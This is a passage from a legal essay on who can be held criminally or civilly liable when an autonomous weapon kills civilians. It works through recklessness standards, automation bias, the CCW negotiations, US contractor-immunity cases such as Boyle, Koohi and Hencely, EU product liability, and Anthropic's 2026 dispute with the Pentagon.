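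The charge drew on Additional Protocol I, which makes "wilfully" attacking civilians a grave breach if it causes death or serious injury. The trial judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but excludes negligence. They relied on the ICRC's commentary, which describes a reckless person as one who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The prosecution also had to show that the attacker knew or should have known that the victims were civilians. If their status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have believed they were combatants.

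This standard suits autonomous weapons better than Article 30 does, because their users are usually aware of a risk rather than a certainty. A commander who has read that a drone confuses buses with troop carriers, and sends it to a bus route anyway, has accepted that it may kill bus passengers.

The ICC is unlikely to adopt the Galić judges' view that "wilfully" includes recklessness. The Rome Statute uses "intentionally" where the Protocol has "wilfully", and ICC judges have held that Article 30 excludes recklessness. Galić also concerned a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians, not an officer who took a risk with an unreliable weapon. The judges' reading matters more for national courts, some of which already apply a similar idea. German law, for example, counts accepting a known possibility as a form of intent.

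Bo expects the mental element in cases about military AI to shift towards knowledge and risk, so that trials would depend on how far the user could foresee and understand the danger. At the ICC, this shift would require an amendment to Article 30 or a much broader reading of it than the judges have adopted so far.

### Negligence, and the bus case under each standard

A negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Outside command responsibility, the Rome Statute does not punish negligent attacks on civilians.

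National law covers some cases that international criminal law does not. The US Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect, and many countries criminalize negligent homicide. Generally only the soldier's own state can bring such charges, because lawful combatants are immune from an enemy's ordinary criminal law for acts of war that are not war crimes.

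The table shows how all four standards apply to the drone that destroyed a civilian bus after nobody responded to its low-confidence notice. This assumes that a court exists to apply each standard.

| Standard | Commander who authorised the drone | Operator who launched it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: meant to hit civilians | Not guilty: chose military vehicles as the target | Not guilty, for the same reason |
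| Knowledge: virtually certain that civilians would be hit | Not guilty, unless he or she knew that a bus was due and that the drone would attack it | Not guilty, unless he or she knew this at launch |
| Recklessness: accepted a known risk | Guilty if he or she knew that the drone confused buses with military vehicles and used it on a bus route anyway | Guilty if he or she knew the same and could have declined to launch |
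| Negligence: missed a risk that a careful person would have noticed | Probably guilty: a careful officer would have asked about bus routes and assigned someone to answer notices | Guilty if checking the area or answering notices was the operator's job |

On the known facts, a conviction is possible only under a negligence standard, and the commander is more likely to be convicted than the operator. Evidence of what the commander had read could establish recklessness, so an email from a test engineer might matter more to the verdict than anything that happened on the day.

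The notice came after the launch. The operator had no reason to think of a bus when pressing the button, and mens rea has to exist at the time of the criminal act, so a prosecutor would have to focus on the failure to call off the drone. Bo expects such omissions to become the main cause of attacks that harm civilians, as humans come to do mostly supervision. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions, because states dropped a draft provision during the negotiations. An operator who recognised the bus and deliberately let the attack continue could still be convicted if judges treated that decision as part of directing the attack. An operator who saw only the words "low confidence" was reckless at most.

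### Heller's comparison with human error

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, accepts that some of these deaths will go unpunished but denies that this problem is unique to machines. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he points out that a soldier commits no war crime by attacking a vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. In a passage that Bo quotes, Heller argues that liability gaps created by machines matter only if they exceed those that human armies already leave.

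Heller expects machines to cause fewer civilian deaths for which nobody is held responsible, because he thinks they should misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do. Soldiers misjudge targets because of fear and anger, which machines lack, and because of habits of thought such as anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first impression.

Two replies appeared in a symposium on his article in the Harvard National Security Journal. Bo's is mainly about the comparison between human and machine error. Armed forces are combining people and software at every stage of targeting, so an error may start with a mislabelled training image, pass through a software recommendation and end with a tired analyst's approval. It makes little sense to attribute such an error to humans or machines alone. Statistics on human targeting errors are also lacking, so the comparison has no baseline, and states have not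 agreed what error rate would make a weapon unlawful. A machine's accuracy in tests describes only its performance on the sample engineers used.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that Heller compares flawed humans with an idealised machine. They describe existing American targeting software that may require a person to approve as many as 80 targets an hour. Heller cites older weapons and practices that already separated the attacker from the choice of victim, including the Mark 46 torpedo, the CAPTOR naval mine and "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place to find out whether anyone is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that a soldier who fires blind still understands what it means to kill someone. That understanding may matter morally, but it does not make the soldier any more liable.

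Bo also argues that Heller treats the existing gap as inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws that mainly criminalise intended harm, and partly to a lack of political will to deal with unintended harm. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of air strikes in which the targeteer blames the commander's pressure, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone can believe that someone else was at fault. An army that calls each such strike a "mistake" may be hiding a pattern it could correct. This is a good reason not to take today's level of impunity as the standard. Bo says less about what the standard should be, beyond a call to rethink the act, the mental element and causation.

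Heller is right that honest mistakes are not an accountability gap, since a human soldier would not have answered for them either. His comparison with human soldiers works less well for reckless shooting. Suppose a gunner sees a vehicle through smoke, thinks it is as likely to be a bus as a troop carrier, and fires. By the standard in Galić, the gunner may well be guilty. A drone that fires at 50 percent confidence outwardly does the same thing, but nobody was reckless at the moment of firing. Someone chose the drone's confidence threshold, perhaps months earlier and with no vehicle in view, based on average results over thousands of images.

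Using a machine can thus turn a decision for which a soldier would have been held responsible into a technical setting for which it is much harder to convict anyone. Heller could reply, correctly, that machines do not kill out of hatred or revenge. Their use might reduce both the number of wrongful deaths and the share of those deaths for which anyone is held responsible.

### Liability without fault

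Legislators could close the gap through strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. In civil law, it often applies to dangerous activities. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, however careful it was. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars. In criminal law, strict liability is mostly limited to minor offences.

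Strict criminal liability for commanders would largely punish bad luck. If a drone errs once in a thousand attacks, an officer who carefully authorised 5,000 of them would almost certainly go to prison, while one who carelessly authorised three would probably go free.

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), a reply to Sparrow, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens try to remove the unfairness through consent. They propose that a person of sufficiently high rank agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a burden that comes with the prestige of the office. If nobody suitable will accept it, they argue, the weapon should not be used.

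The proposal is attractive in practice because an army would have to find a senior person who trusts the weapon before deploying it. But guilt is harder to transfer by consent than debt is. A court would refuse a volunteer's offer to serve a burglar's sentence, because the sentence expresses a judgement about what the burglar did. Spadaro's objection to punishment without fault also applies, since an officer's signature does not make a later malfunction the officer's wrongdoing.

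The consent may not be very free, either. An ambitious colonel's promotion could depend on signing. The people who choose the signatory would also have an incentive to pick someone they consider expendable.

A weaker version of the idea avoids most of these problems. The officer would accept specific duties, such as reviewing test results and making sure that someone answers the drone's notices, and could go to prison only for breaching them. If an error occurred that no one could have prevented, the officer might have to explain it publicly or give up the command. The signed document would also help prosecutors prove knowledge, since an officer who had signed a page stating that the drone confuses buses with troop carriers could hardly claim ignorance later.

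### The operator as a moral crumple zone

Operators are easier to blame than senior officers because they are closest to the event. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system and those who built it. Bo, citing Elish's work, reports that automated systems took over more and more control of flights while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

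An operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame for a wider system's failure, may still be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its weak oversight of drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

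Even operators who pay attention are subject to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it or the system has missed something. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students performed a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Both groups had accurate instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for students without the aid.

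On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British accident summary, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

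Ten days later, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew readied their launchers in response to a false missile track, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. No one had given an order to fire at that moment. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

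A Patriot operator who fires in those conditions does not intend to kill an ally and is probably not reckless. A negligence charge is a greater risk for operators, because investigators who know that the symbol on the screen was wrong can easily conclude that a careful person would have doubted it. Bo cites the idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier choices in the system made inevitable. A fair court would therefore ask whether the operator had the time and information to disagree with the machine, and the authority to stop it. If the bus drone's operator was supervising twenty drones and had three seconds to answer each notice, whoever assigned the twenty drones is more at fault.

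The same problem affects rules that require a human in the loop. An army can satisfy such a rule by giving someone an approval button but no realistic chance of using it well, which leaves the army with a person to blame but little added control.

### The state as deployer

The state also deploys the weapon, and its responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty individual or identifying which officer wrote the mission settings. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state at war is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations of the laws of war where the case demands it.

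The claimant must still show that the state broke a rule. A reasonable mistake about a target may not be a violation. But Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. If a drone is built to request human help, launching it with nobody there to respond looks like a breach of that duty, even if no individual committed a crime.

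Victims have few ways to enforce state responsibility. Foreign courts usually cannot hear their claims because states are immune for wartime acts of their armed forces, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Its proceedings are also slow. The court found in 2005 that Uganda had violated international law in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but it did not order Uganda to pay 325 million dollars until 2022. Uganda owed the money, and the judgment imposed nothing on any of its officers.

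In *War Torts* (2022), Rebecca Crootof writes that the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap" and proposes that states pay for a wider range of civilian harm in war, including harm that breaks no existing rule. Strict liability is easier to justify for a state than for a commander, because a payment need not express blame. The bus passengers' families would receive compensation, which they might not get from a criminal trial. But state liability would give the commander or operator a personal reason to ask about the bus route only if the defence ministry passed some of the cost or criticism down to them.

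### What states have agreed about human responsibility

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, states that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about lethal autonomous weapons systems throughout the weapons' life cycle. States would also have to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible human chain of command. The draft also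 includes a provision on measures to reduce automation bias.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the first of these principles but added that responsibility requires meaningful human control over the weapon. Without that requirement, the text could produce the situation Elish describes, in which an operator is formally responsible for something they cannot control. A rule that a machine cannot bear responsibility also does not establish which human does.

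The group of experts adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group's chair lists the agreed elements, including measures on responsibility and accountability and a requirement of control and human judgement. According to United Nations records of the earlier debate, Peru praised two provisions in the draft final report, on accountability that cannot pass to machines and on a responsible chain of human control and command.

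The bus drone would fall under the report's description of an autonomous weapon, because "military vehicles in this box" is a category of targets. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair explained that a system is covered if people give it a category of targets and it determines which objects in that category to attack. Attacks on a specific group that people have already identified, such as a particular formation, are different.

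According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the report. The final version leaves out references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A reference to traceability would have helped prosecutors, who need to trace a strike back to the settings and the people who chose them. Turkey also put on record that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard.

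The CCW's review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 then had to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states sought such rules and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate".

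On 21 November the conference agreed to a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts will also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Unless national legislators act sooner, anyone charged over an attack before 2028 will almost certainly be judged under the existing law on intent and knowledge.

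### US Directive 3000.09

The United States relies on an internal policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023). Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the department's summary, everyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons must also do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Before deployment, the weapon must have performed adequately under realistic conditions.

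Officials who worked on the 2023 version wrote in War on the Rocks that people often misunderstand it. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and it does not require a human in the loop for each use of force.

The directive may be changing. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank report, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days (by 3 September 2026) and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists no version later than January 2023.

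American targeting doctrine has moved towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous ones. The revision calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

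The directive creates no crime, but its duty of care could support a charge of dereliction against an American officer in the bus case. The prosecutor would have to show that the officer had a duty to arrange for someone to answer the drone's notices, knew or should have known of that duty, and neglected it. The directive's phrase "appropriate care" leaves room to dispute each of these points. There would be much less to dispute if the mission order named the person responsible for answering notices.

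## Liability of the developer

Before any commander authorised the bus drone, somebody at a company trained it to tell troop carriers from other vehicles and may have set the confidence level at which it fires. If that work caused the fatal error, a court could try individual engineers or executives for a crime, or order the company to pay damages. The ICC can only try individuals, because it has no jurisdiction over companies.

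### The programmer as perpetrator

Most writers on criminal liability for autonomous weapons concentrate on the people who use them, but McFarland and McCormack (2014), in *Mind the Gap*, focus on the developers. In a passage that *Rethinking SLIC* quotes, they observe that a highly autonomous weapon could partly or fully displace soldiers from their traditional roles. The people who write the software would then make some of the choices a gunner used to make.

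Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) examines whether developers could be direct perpetrators of a war crime. An engineer who deliberately builds a drone to hunt civilians is an easy case. Bo focuses more on the likelier case, in which nobody at the company wanted the harm.

The prosecutor must first connect the programmer's work to the attack. Criminal courts usually begin by asking whether the accused's conduct was necessary for the harm to happen. Almost everyone who worked on the drone meets that test, including the supplier of its camera, so courts need to narrow it. Under the US Model Penal Code, for crimes of recklessness or negligence, the harm must fall within a risk that the accused was or should have been aware of. Under some German theories, the accused must have created or increased a risk that the law was meant to prevent. Bo combines these ideas with a limit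 based on people's jobs, arguing that programmers should answer for the risks that they could foresee and that it was their job to prevent.

The table applies this approach to several possible causes of a mistaken attack.

| Cause of the error | Could the programmer answer for it? |
|---|---|
| The recognition software is badly designed | Yes in principle, if the programmer could foresee the error |
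| Someone else mislabelled the training images | Probably not, unless the programmer could foresee the problem |
| The enemy jams the drone or feeds it false data | Only if the programmer could foresee the interference and guard against it |
| The enemy changes tactics, so the battlefield no longer resembles the training data | Usually not |
| A confusing screen leads the operator to miss a notice | Probably not: Bo, writing about self-driving cars, places screen design outside the programmer's job |

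Bo acknowledges that "the programmer" is a simplification. Data labellers, component makers and several teams of engineers may contribute to one weapon. Scharf and Bazzy add that each team may know only part of the design. If the software has changed since the attack, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time.

Timing is another obstacle, because a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, and an engineer may have finished the software years before the war. Bo replies that programmers' control continues when their decisions take effect on the battlefield, and that some programmers update a weapon or change its target settings during a conflict. The second reply is stronger, since an engineer who sends a new recognition model to a unit at the front is plainly doing something associated with the war. But someone who wrote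 the original model in peacetime may have had no particular war in mind, which also makes it hard to prove a guilty state of mind at the time of the work.

A prosecutor who can prove causation and the link to a war must still prove mens rea. Carelessness about the drone's trouble with buses is not enough for a war crime. A programmer who knew of the problem and delivered the drone anyway was arguably reckless, but Bo warns that excluding recklessness, as ICC judges have done, would rule out convictions in most of the cases likely to arise.

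National laws on negligent homicide might reach further, because soldiers' immunity from an enemy's ordinary criminal law does not extend to civilian engineers. The country where the bus was destroyed could therefore try to prosecute an engineer whose carelessness contributed to the deaths. But it would first need custody of the engineer, and few governments would extradite one of their own weapons designers to a wartime enemy.

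### Helping someone else commit a crime

Courts have convicted suppliers of helping others commit war crimes. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from the firm that supplied Zyklon B, the poison gas used at Auschwitz. It convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, who were both hanged, but acquitted a technician who had no influence over the sales. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a chemical it used to make mustard gas.

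These cases suggest that executives are more exposed to liability than engineers, because executives decide whether to sell. But both cases involved buyers who committed crimes on purpose, and courts found that the suppliers knew enough about what the buyers were doing. The Rome Statute is stricter in one respect, because Article 25(3)(c) requires a person who aids a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A company that sells a drone to make money usually has no such purpose.

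A supplier can also be an accessory only if someone else commits a crime. In the bus case, neither the commander nor the operator appears to have committed a war crime, so the developer cannot have helped them commit one. Command responsibility fails for the same reason when the only subordinate is a machine.

### Digital co-perpetrators and the Katanga case

Scharf and Bazzy propose treating targeting software as a "digital co-perpetrator" as well as a commander's "digital subordinate". A developer, procurement officer, operator or commander who knowingly relied on a dangerous system could then be an accessory to the resulting crimes. Scharf and Bazzy reject a proposal by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake to borrow the broadest form of joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. That form makes members of a criminal group liable for foreseeable crimes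 they did not intend. Critics call it guilt by association, and the ICC has never used it.

Scharf and Bazzy rely instead on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Prosecutors charged Katanga as a principal in an attack on the village of Bogoro, but in 2014 the ICC convicted him only as an accessory. He had supplied weapons and other support but had not carried out the killings himself. Scharf and Bazzy compare his role to targeting software, which kills nobody by itself but may make an unlawful attack possible. They conclude that a person who contributes to a system despite a known risk of unlawful harm could have the state of mind required of an accessory.

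The judgment only weakly supports that conclusion. Zamani reads the same case as confirming that the ICC requires intent and knowledge, and that foreseeing and tolerating a risk is not enough. The judges convicted Katanga under Article 25(3)(d), which covers contributions to a crime by "a group of persons acting with a common purpose". An accessory must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Katanga was helping fighters who meant to attack civilians. Software has no such intention for a developer to know about, even if it is called a co-perpetrator.

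Scharf and Bazzy also argue that accessory liability would remove developers' incentive to stay ignorant of how their systems work. That would be true of a rule that punished people for risks they should have discovered. A rule that punished them only for risks they knew about could strengthen that incentive, because an executive who never asks for the test results is harder to convict than one who reads them.

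The existing law on accessories could apply to a developer who supports a weapon after delivery. Suppose the maker of the bus drone receives video from the front showing that a unit is deliberately using it against civilian buses. If the company then sends the unit an update that helps the drone find buses, the people who approved the update know what crime they are assisting. The ICC could try them under Article 25(3)(d) without any new theory of machine criminality. To avoid that risk, a company might stop collecting video, which would also prevent its engineers from discovering honest mistakes.

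### The government contractor defence

Crootof (2016) points out in *War Torts* that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. A civil claimant can sue the manufacturer for negligence without proving intent, and under strict product liability may not have to prove carelessness either. In the United States, however, two doctrines protect many military suppliers from such claims.

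The leading case on the first doctrine is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the manufacturer, Sikorsky, had designed the escape hatch badly. It opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut underwater. A jury awarded the family $725,000 under Virginia law, but an appeals court overturned the award.

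By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that federal law can displace a claim of this kind. Its reasoning had several steps:

1. Buying military equipment is a distinctively federal matter. If state courts hold a manufacturer liable for a design the government ordered, the manufacturer will either refuse to build it or charge more.
2. This federal interest does not block every lawsuit. State law gives way only if it conflicts significantly with federal policy, for example if it would require one kind of hatch when the government contract requires another.
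3. Congress has indicated which decisions it wants to protect. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the government for many negligent acts by its employees, but not for decisions that involve official discretion. Choosing a military design is such a decision, since it may mean trading safety for combat effectiveness.
4. A lawsuit against the manufacturer would let a jury second-guess that decision indirectly, and the government would end up paying through higher prices.

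A manufacturer is therefore not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature in dispute. Without the third, a manufacturer could hide a risk to save the contract and still escape liability. The Supreme Court sent Boyle's case back to the appeals court to clarify whether it had properly left the disputed facts to a jury.

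The judges gave two examples of equipment that the defence would not normally cover. If the government orders a standard helicopter by model number, it has shown no particular interest in which way the hatch opens. If it orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet both the contract and a state-law duty to include a safety feature.

Machine learning is hard to place between these examples and Boyle's helicopter. An army might require the bus drone to recognise 95 percent of military vehicles and say nothing about buses. That resembles an order for an air conditioner, because the army has specified a result and left the manufacturer to decide how to achieve it. But if army officials studied the drone's errors, saw that it confused buses with troop carriers, and approved its confidence threshold anyway, the company would have a much better defence.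 A court would still have to decide whether approving a threshold and test results amounts to approving precise specifications for a network whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line.

### How the defence changes the developer's incentives

The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about. It gives the drone's maker good reason to tell the army about the bus problem once engineers find it, but little reason to pay for another month of testing to look for it.

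Justice William Brennan objected more broadly in his dissent. The threat of damages is supposed to make companies prevent any injury that would cost more than its prevention. If it works, military equipment becomes safer and fewer soldiers die, which also benefits the government. Under the majority's rule, a company can escape liability even for an obvious and easily corrected defect if it overlooked the defect and an official approved the plans. Brennan feared that the approval might be only a "rubber stamp" from someone without the expertise to spot the problem.

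Brennan also saw a tension in the majority's argument about prices. If contractors can pass nearly all their legal costs on to the government, the threat of a lawsuit should not affect their conduct much. This weakens both the claim that they need protection and the claim that lawsuits would make them careful. A company that competes for contracts on price would still have some reason to avoid costs that its rivals do not bear.

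The defence is easiest to justify when officials knowingly accepted a danger. For example, an army that wants a light drone able to fly for three hours may decide to leave out a second camera that would reduce mistakes. A jury that later blamed the manufacturer for the missing camera would be punishing it for following the army's decision. One appeals court had limited the defence to contractors that played little part in the design. The majority also rejected that limit, because it worried that such a rule would discourage engineers from contributing what they know.

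### Koohi and the people a weapon is aimed at

The bus passengers' families would face a further obstacle. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes*, which had a computerised air defence system called Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for operating the ship negligently, and sued several companies that helped build Aegis for defects in the system's design.

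The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The judges were willing to hear a case about combat, and noted that American courts had reviewed military decisions before. But the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces "during time of war". The judges held that "time of war" could include an undeclared war, and that the exception applied whether the crew had acted carefully or negligently.

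The court gave three main reasons for the exception. Liability is meant to make people careful, but Congress did not want sailors in combat to hesitate for fear of a lawsuit. Liability also compensates innocent victims, yet it would make little sense to compensate a few victims of negligence when war deliberately harms so many other people. And few Americans would want to punish service members for injuries they caused while defending their own lives.

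These reasons do not apply well to a manufacturer. An engineer who designs a display has months to test it and is not under fire. Making the engineer more cautious need not make a sailor hesitate, and a clearer display might help the crew fire faster at a real threat. Damages against the manufacturer also would not punish anyone for acting in self-defence.

The Ninth Circuit held instead that neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the armed forces direct force in an authorised military action. The judges wrote that Aegis may have been meant to protect American sailors, but that it was not meant to protect the enemy or people associated with the enemy. They noted that the Airbus had left an airport shared with the military, was flying near a combat zone and had not identified itself to the ship as civilian.

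This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a system that identifies targets, which is to distinguish enemies from everyone else, as the laws of war require attackers to do. If a manufacturer owes no duty of care to people its product mistakes for enemies, the victims of the product's most serious failure, such as the bus passengers, would have no claim against the manufacturer, much like the passengers on Flight 655.

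In a 1996 settlement with Iran over the aircraft's destruction, the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal responsibility. The makers of Aegis were not part of that settlement.

### Hencely and the limits of contractor immunity

The U.S. Supreme Court made the American rules less favourable to contractors on 22 April 2026, when it decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. The case concerned a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan by a Taliban operative who worked on the base for the contractor Fluor. According to the army's investigation, Fluor supervised him poorly, let him borrow tools he did not need for his job, and did not escort him off the base as its rules required. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted the bomber and was permanently disabled by the explosion, sued Fluor for negligence.

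Lower courts dismissed the case because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone. The Supreme Court reinstated it, six to three. The majority held that Boyle's defence protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct in dispute, and Fluor's alleged negligence was contrary to its instructions. The majority also reasoned that the combatant-activities exception, if it protects contractors at all, can do so only where their conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision.

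The three dissenting judges warned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the army's decision to let a former Taliban member onto the base. Commanders might have to testify, and a jury might judge wartime policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) adds that the dissenters thought liability could make it harder for the government to use contractors in combat operations. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were expected to rethink risk and pricing, much as the judges in Boyle had predicted.

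The ruling helps victims most when a weapon falls short of what the army ordered. Suppose the contract for the bus drone set a maximum error rate for civilian vehicles and the company delivered a drone that exceeded it. The families could argue that the error was the company's own failure and that no officer had decided to accept it. The company would reply that the launch was a military decision and that, under Koohi, it owed the passengers no duty of care. The majority in Hencely did not mention Koohi, and Hencely was an American soldier, not someone the army had fired on. Courts could therefore still distinguish the passengers' situation from his.

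Hencely may also matter for companies that send engineers to maintain or update weapons during a war. The majority distinguished Sikorsky's contract to supply equipment in Boyle from Fluor's contract to perform services. An engineer who installs the wrong recognition model at a forward base, against the army's instructions, looks much more like Fluor's supervisors than Sikorsky's designers.

Congress could change these rules. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, from restoring broad protection for contractors in combat to removing it altogether. Congress has already given contractors express protection for atomic weapons tests.

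### Product liability in the European Union

European law has no general equivalent of the contractor defence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, and contains no general exclusion for weapons. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can sometimes presume a defect. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

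A claim about the bus drone would still be difficult. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, but weapons are designed to cause harm. A soldier whose own drone turned back and exploded could straightforwardly argue that it was defective. A bus passenger would have to persuade a court that people near a battlefield are entitled to expect a weapon to recognise a bus. The ban on attacking civilians supports that argument, but it binds those who carry out attacks and does not set a safety standard for products.

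The manufacturer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though member states may restrict this defence. Some of the evidence may be a military secret. If the attack took place outside the EU, the court would first have to decide which country's law applied.

When damages claims fail, the main pressure on a developer comes from its customer. A defence ministry can demand a lower error rate, withhold payment or buy from someone else. These incentives can be powerful, but they depend on how much the ministry cares about a particular error, and the bus passengers have no say in the contract.

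### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A developer can also object before a weapon exists, by refusing to supply technology for a certain purpose. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to include terms allowing "any lawful use" in its contracts for AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, already supplied the Pentagon but wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

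Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept the new terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement the day before. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept pace with AI's ability to combine scattered data into a detailed picture of a person's life. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

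The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to letting a supplier set the limits. It argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, that officials are responsible for obeying it, and that a company's restrictions could endanger troops during an operation. The argument has some democratic force, since voters can remove a government but not a software company's management.

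About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and one designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while the case continued, which left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts.

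### A supplier's refusal and a soldier's

Anthropic's refusal resembles a soldier's in some ways but is quite different in others. Like a soldier, the company suffered consequences for refusing, and it gave a reason the Pentagon could use, which was that the technology was unreliable.

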